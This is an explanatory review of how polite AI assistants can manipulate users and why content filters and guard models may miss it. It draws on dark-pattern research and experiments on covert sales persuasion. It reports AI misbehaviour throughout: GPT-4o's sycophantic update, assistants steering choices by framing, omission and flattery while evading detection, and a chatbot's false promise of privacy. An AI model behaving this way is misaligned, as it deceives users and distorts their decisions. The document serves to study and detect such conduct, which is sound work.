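*DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) takes the category "mental manipulation" from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with 19 categories of harm. The definition covers replies that try to unduly influence the user's thoughts, emotions or decisions by deceptive, coercive or psychologically exploitative means. It describes harm to the user and doesn't require rude language.

Whether the cancellation reply counts depends largely on what "unduly" means, and a filter would need a definition of that word. The reply contains no false statement and no threat. Its remark about the streak might exploit the user's reluctance to lose something, but it is also a fact that some users would want to know.

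Luo used LLM judges, which are language models asked to decide whether another model's reply shows a given behaviour. The experiment compared four setups: a single judge, a pair in which the second judge corrects the first, a debate between judges, and a majority vote. The pair and the vote gave the best results overall. The debate caught more of the harmful replies but flagged too many borderline ones. Polite manipulation is likely to produce many borderline cases.

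### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI overlooked this kind of behaviour in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though it had a written rule against it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised users at the expense of accuracy. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

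Before launch, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

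Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company weighed the testers' unease against positive results from users and decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

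OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

These were tests before launch, not a filter on live conversations, and OpenAI does not say in its account whether any filter flagged the replies. Still, the safety tests that could have stopped the launch had the same gap as the usual hazard lists, because they mainly looked for users trying to do harm and in this case the users were at risk.

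The user trial made the model's sycophancy harder to detect. OpenAI thinks one likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's trials of new models rely partly on the same ratings, so users who enjoy flattery would have helped train the model to flatter and then helped it pass the trial. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

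### What the text of a reply leaves out

In the cancellation example, a filter that reads both messages has plenty of evidence, because the user asked how to cancel and the answer contains no instructions. This is easier to detect than a slanted comparison of phone contracts, where nothing in the conversation indicates that a price is missing.

But whether the reply is manipulative depends on what the user wants and what the company has told the assistant. If the user wrote last week, "If I ever try to cancel, remind me why I started," the assistant is doing roughly what they asked, although it should still explain how to cancel. If the company handles cancellations only by telephone and never told the assistant, the assistant is merely badly informed. Meta's standard format for Llama Guard 4 has places for the user's and assistant's messages, but none for the operator's instructions.

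Developers don't normally expect a filter to check facts either, such as whether people who rejoin really pay more. Waibl and colleagues did not verify the factual claims in their harmful replies, reasoning that a filter's job is to classify harmful intent and types of content. That is reasonable for a reply about breaking into a computer, which a filter can flag from its subject alone, but not for a slanted comparison.

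An assistant could also spread its reasons over several messages, so that each one looks like ordinary conversation. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models playing AI companions, such as friends or romantic partners, while another model played a user who pushed them towards harmful behaviour. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% when the companion replied once to 28.1% when it replied seven times. In 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, the companion's first reply was safe. These figures cover thirteen categories, including sexual content and hate speech, so they don't measure how often manipulation occurs. But they suggest that tests with one question and one answer, such as BELLS-O, miss much of what goes wrong in longer conversations.

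### Courteous wording

The argument that polite wording helps manipulation pass content filters is strongest for toxicity classifiers, since there is no obvious reason they would give thanks, sympathy and good wishes a high score.

Guard models and general-purpose models depend much less on tone. The replies in BELLS-O that give advice on wearing down someone's confidence insult nobody in the conversation, but the best systems still caught most of them because of their subject matter.

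Models can still struggle when a text's wording doesn't match its effect. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how moderation models and general-purpose models handle reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. The models' agreement with human judgements was low, though people also found these cases difficult. Polite manipulation is the reverse problem, with friendly words and a harmful effect. Models may not fail equally in both directions, but in both cases they need to consider the situation as well as the wording.

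### Can a developer just add a category?

Some newer guard models work from whatever policy the developer gives them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to check, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A developer could write a rule forbidding the assistant from arguing for staying without giving the steps when a user asks how to cancel. The model would quite likely catch such a reply.

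Nandwana and colleagues developed Roblox Guard 1.0 with a similar aim. They trained the model on more than 384,000 examples from several sources and kept each source's categories and definitions, so that it would learn to apply whatever list of categories it receives instead of memorising one. They report that it generalises well to unfamiliar lists.

This is a serious objection. A developer who uses such a model can add manipulation of the user to the list, so the first two premises no longer explain why a filter would miss it. The courteous tone should matter less too, since the model classifies text by its meaning. Only the dependence on outside facts remains, and a developer can partly address this by giving the model the price list, the operator's instructions and the earlier conversation. That is feasible for a company's own subscriptions but much harder for an assistant that answers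 questions about any product or medical treatment.

OpenAI also leaves the policy to the developer. A company that has told its assistant to delay cancellations has little reason to add a rule against doing so.

Even a well-meaning developer may find that the model applies the new rule poorly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if the model got every policy right. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, while GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right in about 47% of cases, if its errors were independent. But OpenAI warns that classifiers trained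 on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests considering one for more complex risks, which surely include manipulation.

Reasoning about a policy also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI does not apply its own internal version, Safety Reasoner, to everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content for Safety Reasoner to examine. Conversations about biology are fairly easy to find by their vocabulary, and a company could similarly pick out every conversation that mentions cancelling. But a slanted comparison can turn up in a conversation about almost anything, so a fast classifier would have no topic to search for.

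Adding a definition does not reliably improve a model's judgement either. In a side experiment, Waibl and colleagues asked four general-purpose models to sort users' requests into harmful and harmless, using either a very short instruction or a longer one that included all eleven of the benchmark's categories. With the longer instruction, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.8% for GPT-5.2 and by one or two percentage points for two other models, but rose from 74.5% to 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Waibl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that longer instructions may lead some models to overthink and invent exceptions. *Policy Over Purpose* reports similarly mixed results for reclaimed slurs. Definitions improved some judgements and made others worse, and the models often repeated the definition instead of reasoning about the context.

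A filter that repeated the definition of manipulation in this way might pass the cancellation reply because it contains no deception or coercion.

### The nearest tests

No published study appears to have tested general content filters on polite replies in which an ordinary assistant manipulates its user. The closest evidence comes from AI companions, where manipulation tends to be more emotional.

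Liao and colleagues tested existing guard models on their companion conversations and found that the models were poor at detecting manipulation, control and other harms specific to relationships. They also trained their own guard model, CompanionGuard, on failures from those conversations. It reached a macro-F1 of 68.3%, an F1 score averaged so that every category counts equally. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, given a matching policy, scored about 37%. This comparison is the most direct evidence against the idea that adding a new category is enough, but it favors CompanionGuard, which learned from the same kind of conversations that the researchers used to test it. The scores also combine manipulation with twelve other categories.

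*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested twenty language models as judges of 2,123 real conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. The models sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or none. The stronger models had high accuracy overall but had trouble with manipulation and wrongly flagged some harmless conversations. Users probably don't post their most ordinary conversations, so the mix of cases may be unusual.

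*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports more encouraging results for custom policies. Its SHIELD system is a language model with custom instructions for spotting unhealthy emotional dynamics in companion chats. Across five chatbot models, it reduced the share of inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% and left 95% of appropriate interactions intact. If only 1% of replies were inappropriate, though, a system with the same rates would prevent five to eight inappropriate replies in every 1,000 and interfere with about 50 appropriate ones.

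These studies make it plausible that current filters would miss the cancellation reply, but nobody has measured this. The evidence comes from written policies and from tests on other kinds of material. A simple first test would be to add a sentence to the reply explaining how to cancel, then run both versions through the same filter. If the scores barely differ, the filter is not detecting the obstruction.

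## How interface research identifies and measures dark patterns

Researchers test web pages by showing some people a suspect page and others a plain one, then counting how many in each group sign up. Changing one sentence in an assistant's reply and checking whether the change has any effect is a similar test. Researchers also need shared names for the designs and a way to find them on thousands of sites.

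### Classifying dark patterns

Many of Brignull's original names, such as "roach motel", describe particular tricks. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, looked for the strategies behind such tricks in 118 examples that practitioners had identified. They found five:

- Nagging: interrupting the user persistently, for instance with the same request.
- Obstruction: making a process harder than it need be, so that people give up.
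- Sneaking: hiding, disguising or delaying information that matters to the user.
- Interface interference: making some options on the screen more prominent than others.
- Forced action: requiring people to do something extra before they can get what they came for.

The categories overlap a little. *The dark side of UX Design*, UXP2's website for the research project, classifies designs that prevent people from comparing prices as obstruction. The phone comparison that leaves out the lower price could count as either obstruction or sneaking.

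Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, describe designs by how they affect a decision. They use five attributes:

| Attribute | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Are some choices harder to take than others? | A large button to accept cookies, with the opt-out on another page |
| Covert | Is the design's effect hidden from users? | An unattractive third option that makes one of the others look better |
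| Deceptive | Does it create false beliefs, including by omission? | A "limited-time" discount that starts again when the page reloads |
| Hides information | Does it obscure or delay something users need to know? | Extra charges that appear at the end of the checkout |
| Restrictive | Does it reduce the choices available? | Registration only through a social media account |

A design can have one or more of these attributes. Confirmshaming is asymmetric, but Mathur and colleagues don't class it as covert, since people can see what the wording is meant to do. Their scheme therefore includes open guilt trips, which the hidden-influence account of manipulation leaves out.

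Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged ten academic and regulatory classifications into an ontology, a shared vocabulary with standard definitions. It has 64 types on three levels. According to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025), the two upper levels apply to any technology, while the lowest is specific to a context. For example, when a web page hides its unsubscribe button, the broad strategy is obstruction, the narrower form is making it harder to leave than to join, and the hidden button is the version specific to web pages. A chat window may have no button to hide, but an assistant can still make leaving harder than joining. Researchers can therefore keep the upper levels and look for new types at the lowest level.

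### A crawl of 11,000 shops

Collections of examples can't show how common dark patterns are, because people send in the ones that annoyed them. Mathur and colleagues tried to measure how common they are on shopping sites, mostly using software, with human judgement at the end.

They narrowed a list of 361,102 popular websites to 19,455 English-language shops. Their crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of these sites. A second crawler acted like a customer, choosing a size or colour, adding the product to the basket and going on towards the checkout without paying. In a check of 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

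The software then split each page into segments, which are small visible blocks of text such as a button label or a stock notice. It also captured text that appeared while the page was open, such as a pop-up. This produced about 13 million segments, many of them duplicates, because many shops have a button labelled "Add to cart". The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same text, and then removed duplicates, which left about 1.3 million segments.

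The software counted the words in each segment, summarised the counts in three numbers, and grouped segments with similar numbers into 10,277 clusters. Mathur and colleagues used the clusters so that a person could scan similar texts quickly, and did not expect the clustering itself to identify dark patterns.

One researcher went through all the clusters and kept 1,768 that might be of interest. Two researchers then coded a sample of 200, checking screenshots and visiting the sites for context. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They discussed and resolved their disagreements, and one of them coded the remaining clusters.

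The team found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those it checked. More popular shops were more likely to have them. The most common were messages about low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other customers were doing (313). The team also found 169 cases of confirmshaming, 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and 7 shops that added products to the basket without asking.

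Mathur and colleagues call their total a lower bound because they analysed only text and so missed tricks that depend on colour or layout. The counts for each type also depend on which pages the crawler visited. It went to product, basket and checkout pages but never tried to cancel anything, so the count of 31 is probably a poor estimate of how many shops make cancelling hard.

The wording of a timer was not enough to show whether it was deceptive, because a genuine timer and a deceptive one can look the same on a single visit. The researchers therefore revisited the sites every four hours for five days. They found that 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive, because the clock restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the deadline. Some other deceptions were visible in the pages' code. For example, several shops used a random number generator to produce the number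 of people supposedly looking at a product.

### Mild and aggressive designs

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, used a fake service to test whether dark patterns change what people do, which a crawl can't show. When deciding whether to sign up, some people saw mild dark patterns, some saw aggressive ones, and a control group saw none. According to the University of Chicago Law School's summary, people in the mild group were more than twice as likely to subscribe as the control group, and people in the aggressive group were nearly four times as likely.

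If 10 of every 100 people in the control group had subscribed, these ratios would mean more than 20 in the mild group and nearly 40 in the aggressive group. If the mild design put nobody off, at least half of its subscribers signed up because of it, but the experiment can't show which ones.

The mild group was also less likely to get angry. This makes mild designs a greater concern for anyone looking for polite manipulation, even though aggressive designs had the larger effect. Angry customers complain, and complaints are one of the main ways companies and regulators learn of a problem. A company that tries a mild design may see only that sales have risen, and keep it. Similarly, trial users seemed to like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

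A polite assistant that gives customers three friendly reasons to stay resembles the mild condition, since few customers would protest. However, the experiment tested a web interface, and a conversation could have a larger or smaller effect, so its ratios can't be applied to assistants.

### Recognising a design and still feeling its pull

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in the UK to find out whether people could protect themselves by learning to spot these designs. Each participant saw ten interfaces, nine with dark patterns and one without, for 10 to 40 seconds each. They described anything that might influence their behaviour and what the company hoped to gain by it. The researchers then explained the dark patterns and asked participants to rate, from −2 to 2, how likely each design was to influence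 them.

| Design | Participants who fully identified it | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page with high-demand and limited-time messages | 84% | 0.39 |
| Confirmshaming in a clothes shop | 71% | −0.85 |
| One-sided explanation of face recognition | 53% | −0.03 |
| Next episode plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| Account page with hidden information and confusing wording | 16% | 0.36 |

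The hotel page was the easiest to identify, but participants rated it as more influential than most other designs. Confirmshaming was also easy to identify, and participants thought it was the least likely to work on them. People who spotted more of the designs reported slightly less influence overall. Being generally aware that websites try to manipulate users made no difference on average.

These are participants' guesses about themselves, and some may have guessed too low out of pride, especially about shaming. They also knew to look for tricks, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer. The survey is therefore better evidence of which designs are hard to notice than of how strongly each one influences people.

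The face recognition page is the closest to a slanted reply from an assistant. It listed the benefits of turning the feature on and the drawbacks of leaving it off, but not the risks of turning it on. One participant thought it was simply explaining both sides. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues point out that people can't notice an omission unless they have an accurate idea of what should be there. People who ask an assistant to compare two contracts usually ask because they don't know what the comparison should include.

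### Measuring against a neutral comparison

Luguri and Strahilevitz did not have to rely on participants' guesses, because they had a control group. Their method needs a neutral comparison, the version people would have met without the suspected manipulation. Researchers assign people to one version or the other at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else, and then subtract:

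effect = share who choose the option after the suspect version − share who choose it after the neutral version

In the phone case, suppose 60% of people who read the slanted reply chose the more expensive contract, compared with 35% of those who read a reply with both prices. The omission would have raised that contract's share by 25 percentage points.

Small effects require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 200 people in each group. For a rise from 10% to 12%, they need about 3,800. Even the smaller rise would mean 200,000 changed decisions if an assistant advised ten million people.

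The neutral version of a ticked box is obviously an empty one, but for other designs it can be hard to choose. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes a more general rule based on the standard way of providing the same function. A design is a dark pattern if it lacks part of the standard function and the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. If subscriptions normally include a way to cancel online, a shop that requires a phone call is using a dark pattern under this rule.

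Some requests to an assistant have a standard answer in this sense. A reply to "How do I cancel?" should contain the steps. But advice on whether to take a job has no standard form, and two honest advisers might write very different replies. A tester could compare the assistant's advice with what the same model writes when the operator's instructions are removed. That would measure the effect of the instructions but miss any slant from training, which would appear in both versions. Comparing the advice with a reply written by well-informed people might reveal both kinds of slant, but it would also introduce the writers' opinions.

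As with Google DeepMind's experiments, an effect on people's decisions doesn't by itself prove manipulation, because they may have responded to good information. The attributes that Mathur and colleagues use to describe dark patterns help distinguish the two, because a reply that changes decisions is much more suspicious if it hides information than if it adds some.

### The patterns in conversation

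The table shows six common patterns as invented replies from a hotel-booking assistant. The last column gives a possible neutral comparison for each.

| Pattern | In a conversation | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Prepares a booking with breakfast that nobody asked for, then asks "Shall I confirm?" | Asks whether the user wants breakfast |
| Hidden information | Recommends the refundable room and mentions the cheaper one only if asked | Gives both rooms with their prices |
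| Obstruction | Answers a request to cancel with questions about the reason | Cancels, or explains how to |
| Confirmshaming | "The basic room is fine if your family's comfort isn't a priority." | "The basic room is available. Shall I book it?" |
| Nagging | Brings up the loyalty card in four more replies after the user has declined it | Accepts the first refusal |
| Sneaking | Shortens the user's complaint to a hotel and drops the demand for a refund | Shortens it and keeps the demand |

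As in the phone comparison, the reply alone is often not enough to identify a dark pattern. Detecting sneaking requires the user's original text, and detecting nagging requires the earlier conversation. DarkBench, a benchmark for chatbots, tests for sneaking, defined much as it is in the table.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, has published a much longer adaptation of dark patterns to chatbots. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected dark patterns from earlier research, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and worked out how each might appear there. They identified 37 patterns in five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, keeping people engaged at the cost of their autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. They were especially interested in chatbots that people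 use for company or emotional support.

Some of Joshi and colleagues' examples are ordinary interface patterns that surround a conversation. ChatGPT sometimes shows a pop-up suggesting a break after long use. In the version they show, the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the way out is faint text that reads "This was helpful". Researchers can study that pop-up with the same methods they use for any web page.

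Other dark patterns have moved from the interface into the text. Social media sites use infinite scrolling, which removes the natural stopping point. Joshi and colleagues see a chat equivalent in replies that end by offering one more piece of information. They also tested a pattern in which a company implies that information will stay private. When a user wanted to tell Meta AI a secret, it replied that it wouldn't tell a soul, although companies can read and use such conversations. This pattern carries over to chat convincingly because the promise is false and encourages people to disclose more.

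Joshi and colleagues' example of "privacy zuckering", which means getting people to share more than they intended, is weaker. When a user asked about furniture for a particular style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked about the room's dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. A good furniture salesperson would ask the same things. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can be helpful and that the concern is persistent requests, so one round of questions is poor evidence of a dark pattern. If a comparison showed that users who answered got no better advice than users who didn't, the questions would look more like data collection.

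They also count hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, even when they result from a technical fault. Under the rule in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, a false statement would count only if it benefited the chatbot's owner. The broader list makes sense for protecting users, since a wrong answer can hurt them whoever gains from it. But it is too broad for detecting manipulation, because a detector using it would flag every factual mistake.

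Some of the 37 patterns have not been seen in use. Joshi and colleagues say that they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet observed a chatbot demanding payment to preserve what a user already has. Their list helps testers decide what to look for, but it doesn't show how common each pattern is or how much it changes behaviour.

### Where the analogy is weakest

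Mathur and colleagues could reduce 13 million segments to 1.3 million because shops repeat one another's wording. Many confirmshaming links begin with "No thanks", so clustering similar texts revealed dozens of them at once. A language model can discourage people from cancelling in thousands of ways without repeating a sentence. Grouping its replies by their words would miss the similarity, though a model that compares meanings might find it.

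A generated reply is also hard to reproduce. Joshi and colleagues warn that their examples show how a pattern can appear, and that another tester may get a different answer. A single screenshot is therefore weaker evidence about an assistant than about a web page. Testers have to ask the same thing many times and report how often the pattern appears. Even then they can miss rare behaviour. If an assistant leaves out the cheapest hotel in one of every 50 replies, a tester who collects 50 replies has a 36% chance of seeing no omission.

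Personalisation makes this harder. An assistant with a memory may write one reply for someone who has mentioned being lonely and another for a tester with a new account. Interface researchers have met a milder form of the problem, and Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues summarise a later version of the attributes that includes unequal treatment of users. Testers could look for unequal treatment in chat by creating accounts with different invented histories and sending the same request from each. Real histories would be more informative, but they contain material that people expect a company to keep private.

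The crawler also had an obvious route, from product to basket to checkout, but conversations have no such route. A tester can script the user's messages or have a second language model play the user, as Liao and colleagues did with AI companions, but real users will take conversations in directions that neither method covered.

Websites change too, so they differ less from an assistant's replies than they may seem to. Mathur and colleagues could not check notices that a shop's own server generated, because they had no access to the relevant code. In one respect, an assistant is easier to test. Few shops would let an outsider rebuild their checkout for an experiment, but a researcher can change a single fact given to an assistant, such as which hotel pays the operator a commission, and request a thousand new replies in an afternoon.

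Intention is a deeper difference between interfaces and assistants. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces "whose designers knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them, and somebody wrote the code that generated those false shopper counts. An assistant's slanted reply may be unintended, so Joshi and colleagues include patterns that emerge from a model's behaviour without anyone having planned them. They add that companies still influence the outcome, since developers can tune a model to prolong conversations or favour certain products, and platforms differ in which patterns they show.

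The neutral comparison requires no knowledge of intent, since it measures only what people do. Finding the cause of a slant is harder, because a language model has no readable line of code that makes it leave out a hotel. The direction of the errors can provide a clue. Suppose half the hotels in a city pay the operator a commission. If the assistant's omissions were random, they should affect both groups about equally. If 36 of the 40 hotels it wrongly leaves out pay no commission, chance is an unlikely explanation. Repeating the test without the operator's instructions would then help show whether the slant comes from those instructions or from training.

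## Steering by framing, omission and flattery

An assistant that earns a commission from one of two hotels can describe that hotel more warmly, leave out the other, or compliment a guest who already prefers the hotel that pays the commission. It can do all of this politely and without saying anything false. Researchers have measured the effects of slanted descriptions and flattery on thousands of people, but there is less evidence on omission.

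### Framing

Framing means presenting the same facts so that one option looks better or worse. In a comparison, it often takes the form of unequal length, warmth and detail. Suppose a student who commutes by train asks a shop's assistant to compare two laptops at the same price. It answers:

"The Aster weighs only 1.2 kg, so you'll hardly notice it on the train, and the battery lasts ten hours. Students love the bright screen. The Birch is a solid machine too, though the keyboard can take some getting used to."

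Suppose everything in the reply is true, but the Birch weighs the same as the Aster and its battery lasts two hours longer. The reply gives three reasons to buy the Aster, connects one of them to the student's commute, and mentions that other students like the laptop. It gives the Birch a bland compliment and a warning. A student who knows neither laptop will probably conclude from these descriptions that the Aster is better.

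In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well sales talk works in a chat. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the US each choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants used either an ordinary search page or an assistant that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these should have suited the participants no better than the rest. People who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

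| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Listed them first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | Showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive assistant | Showed them first and tried to persuade people to take them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive assistant with labels | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
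| Covert assistant | Tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The persuasive and neutral assistants differed only in the instruction to persuade. That instruction raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Replacing the search page with the neutral assistant made no significant difference, so the effect came from what the model wrote, not the chat format.

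Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive assistant noticed any bias. Those who did could usually say which book it was promoting.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the persuasive models wrote 67 more words, on average, about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The models almost always praised the sponsored books in superlatives. They were much more likely to add caveats to the unsponsored books (a gap of 55 percentage points) or to describe them in a flat, cursory way (42 points). Some descriptions embellished the facts, but outright fabrication was rare.

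Conversations most often ended with a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives. Hedging about the other books had the strongest association with this outcome, followed by flat descriptions of them. Praise for the sponsored books showed no clear association, probably because nearly every conversation contained it. These are only correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, and a hesitant customer may have prompted more hedging. But they suggest that how a model describes the alternatives is a better sign of steering than how much it praises the sponsored book.

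The covert assistant toned most of this down. The gap in length shrank from 67 words to 29, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 percentage points to 8. The assistant still often hedged about the unsponsored books. It persuaded fewer people, but it also left less for anyone to notice.

### Sponsorship labels

More than half of the participants chose a promoted book even when the promotions were labelled. In this version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and marked each promoted book "Sponsored", a label shoppers already know from search pages.

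The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Going by the published standard errors, the true effect of the label could be anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to an increase of about one. The label may therefore help a little, but the experiment rules out that it cancels most of the persuasion. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable than the others.

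The model's sales talk was almost the same with the label, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the advice they were reading.

Whether the steering hurt anyone is less clear. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. When the researchers explained the experiment and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasive version, including the labelled one, compared with one point for the search page.

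Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. The catalogue may also help explain the result. Its books came from readers' lists of the best of the past two decades and cost no more than $10, so people steered from one well-liked novel to another lost very little. The experiment shows that a polite assistant can strongly influence choices, but not how much someone choosing a pension could lose.

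### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

Most of the persuasive assistant's victims noticed nothing, but an earlier British experiment gives reason to doubt that a more alert public would be safe. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels with similar ratings and prices, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants first spent ten minutes asking a shopping assistant about the books, then said which one they would want to buy.

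The assistant ran on GPT-4. Its instructions were to favour one of the two books subtly, by stressing that book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses, but not to lie. It favoured each book in about half of the conversations, and mentioned the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about nine times.

The assistant was good at tailoring its pitch to each participant. It recommended *Kafka on the Shore* to one who liked thrillers, citing the book's suspense and puzzle-like plot. It recommended *Norwegian Wood* to another who preferred character-driven stories to magical ones. When a third leaned towards *Norwegian Wood* while the assistant was promoting *Kafka on the Shore*, it praised the choice, then added that many readers find *Kafka on the Shore* fascinating.

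Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The experiment had no neutral group, so this figure compares steering in opposite directions. If the steering was equally strong both ways, each direction moved roughly 18% of people away from what they would have chosen after a neutral conversation. That is about half the effect in the American experiment, but the comparison is only rough because the two experiments differ in many ways, including the models and the number of books.

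About 61% of participants correctly said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of them knew which book it favoured. The steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed it. The effect may have been somewhat stronger among those who noticed nothing, though the evidence for a difference was weak.

All participants had been told in the instructions that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. This, and a possible bonus for correctly answering the question about steering, may explain why so many more people noticed than in the American experiment. But a customer can know about a bias without knowing how far to correct for it. The assistant gave mostly good reasons for reading *Norwegian Wood*, and participants had little other information to judge by.

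The purchase was imaginary, so participants had little to lose by going along with the assistant. With their own money at stake, they might have resisted more, or at least checked a second source.

### Omission

A user asks a pharmacy's assistant what to take for hay fever. The assistant compares two branded tablets fairly but does not mention that the pharmacy also sells an unbranded tablet with the same active ingredient for a quarter of the price.

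A careful reader could have noticed that the laptop reply was lopsided and asked about the Birch's battery. The hay fever reply is balanced, and neither counting its words, caveats and compliments nor checking each sentence against the facts would reveal a problem.

To find the missing tablet, a tester needs a fuller answer to compare with the reply. One way to build it is to list every product in the pharmacy's catalogue that meets the user's request, without looking at what the assistant recommended. The tester then crosses out the products that the reply mentions. Some of the remaining products will be unimportant, since a pharmacy may stock thirty hay fever remedies. Finally, the tester estimates which of them would have changed the user's mind.

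A randomised experiment can settle that last step by showing some people a version of the answer that mentions the unbranded tablet. If half of them choose it, the assistant left out something important, but if only 2% do, it was probably just keeping the answer short.

Neither of the book experiments tested omission in this way, because the rival books remained available to participants. The nearest result is that participants tended to choose a sponsored book when the other books were described flatly. Giving a rival only half a sentence is close to leaving it out. Similarly, in interface research, only about half of the people shown a one-sided explanation of face recognition fully recognised the trick, even though they knew to look for one.

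In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with an assistant that used dark patterns at set points in the conversation. Participants followed its advice 29% of the time when it favoured a brand, compared with 60% to 77% for the other patterns. The researchers think the brand figure may be lower because the assistant named both alternatives, which made the slant easier to scrutinise. They did not test that explanation, and the book experiments show that people can be steered even when they can see the alternatives. But if naming a rival helps people resist at all, leaving it out should make steering easier.

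An assistant can also steer by leaving out a question. If it asks the hay fever sufferer about drowsiness and the size of the tablets but never about money, it has no reason to bring up the cheap option. Its recommendation may still follow reasonably from everything the user told it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering by simulation, using invented shoppers with preset preferences. It offers evidence of what a shopping agent could do, but not of how people would respond. In an audit, the fuller answer would need to include the questions a disinterested pharmacist would have asked.

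### Flattery

People often ask for advice because they are unsure whether they are right. An adviser's agreement is a useful second opinion only if the adviser would have disagreed with them had they been wrong.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance they were right in a quarrel. An honest friend would back them 90% of the time if they were right and 20% if they were wrong. If the friend backs them, the chance that they were right rises to 90 ÷ (90 + 20), or about 82%. A sycophantic assistant might back them 95% of the time if they were right and 90% if they were wrong, so its support should raise the chance only to 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or about 51%. A user who trusts the assistant as they would the friend will be far too confident that they were right.

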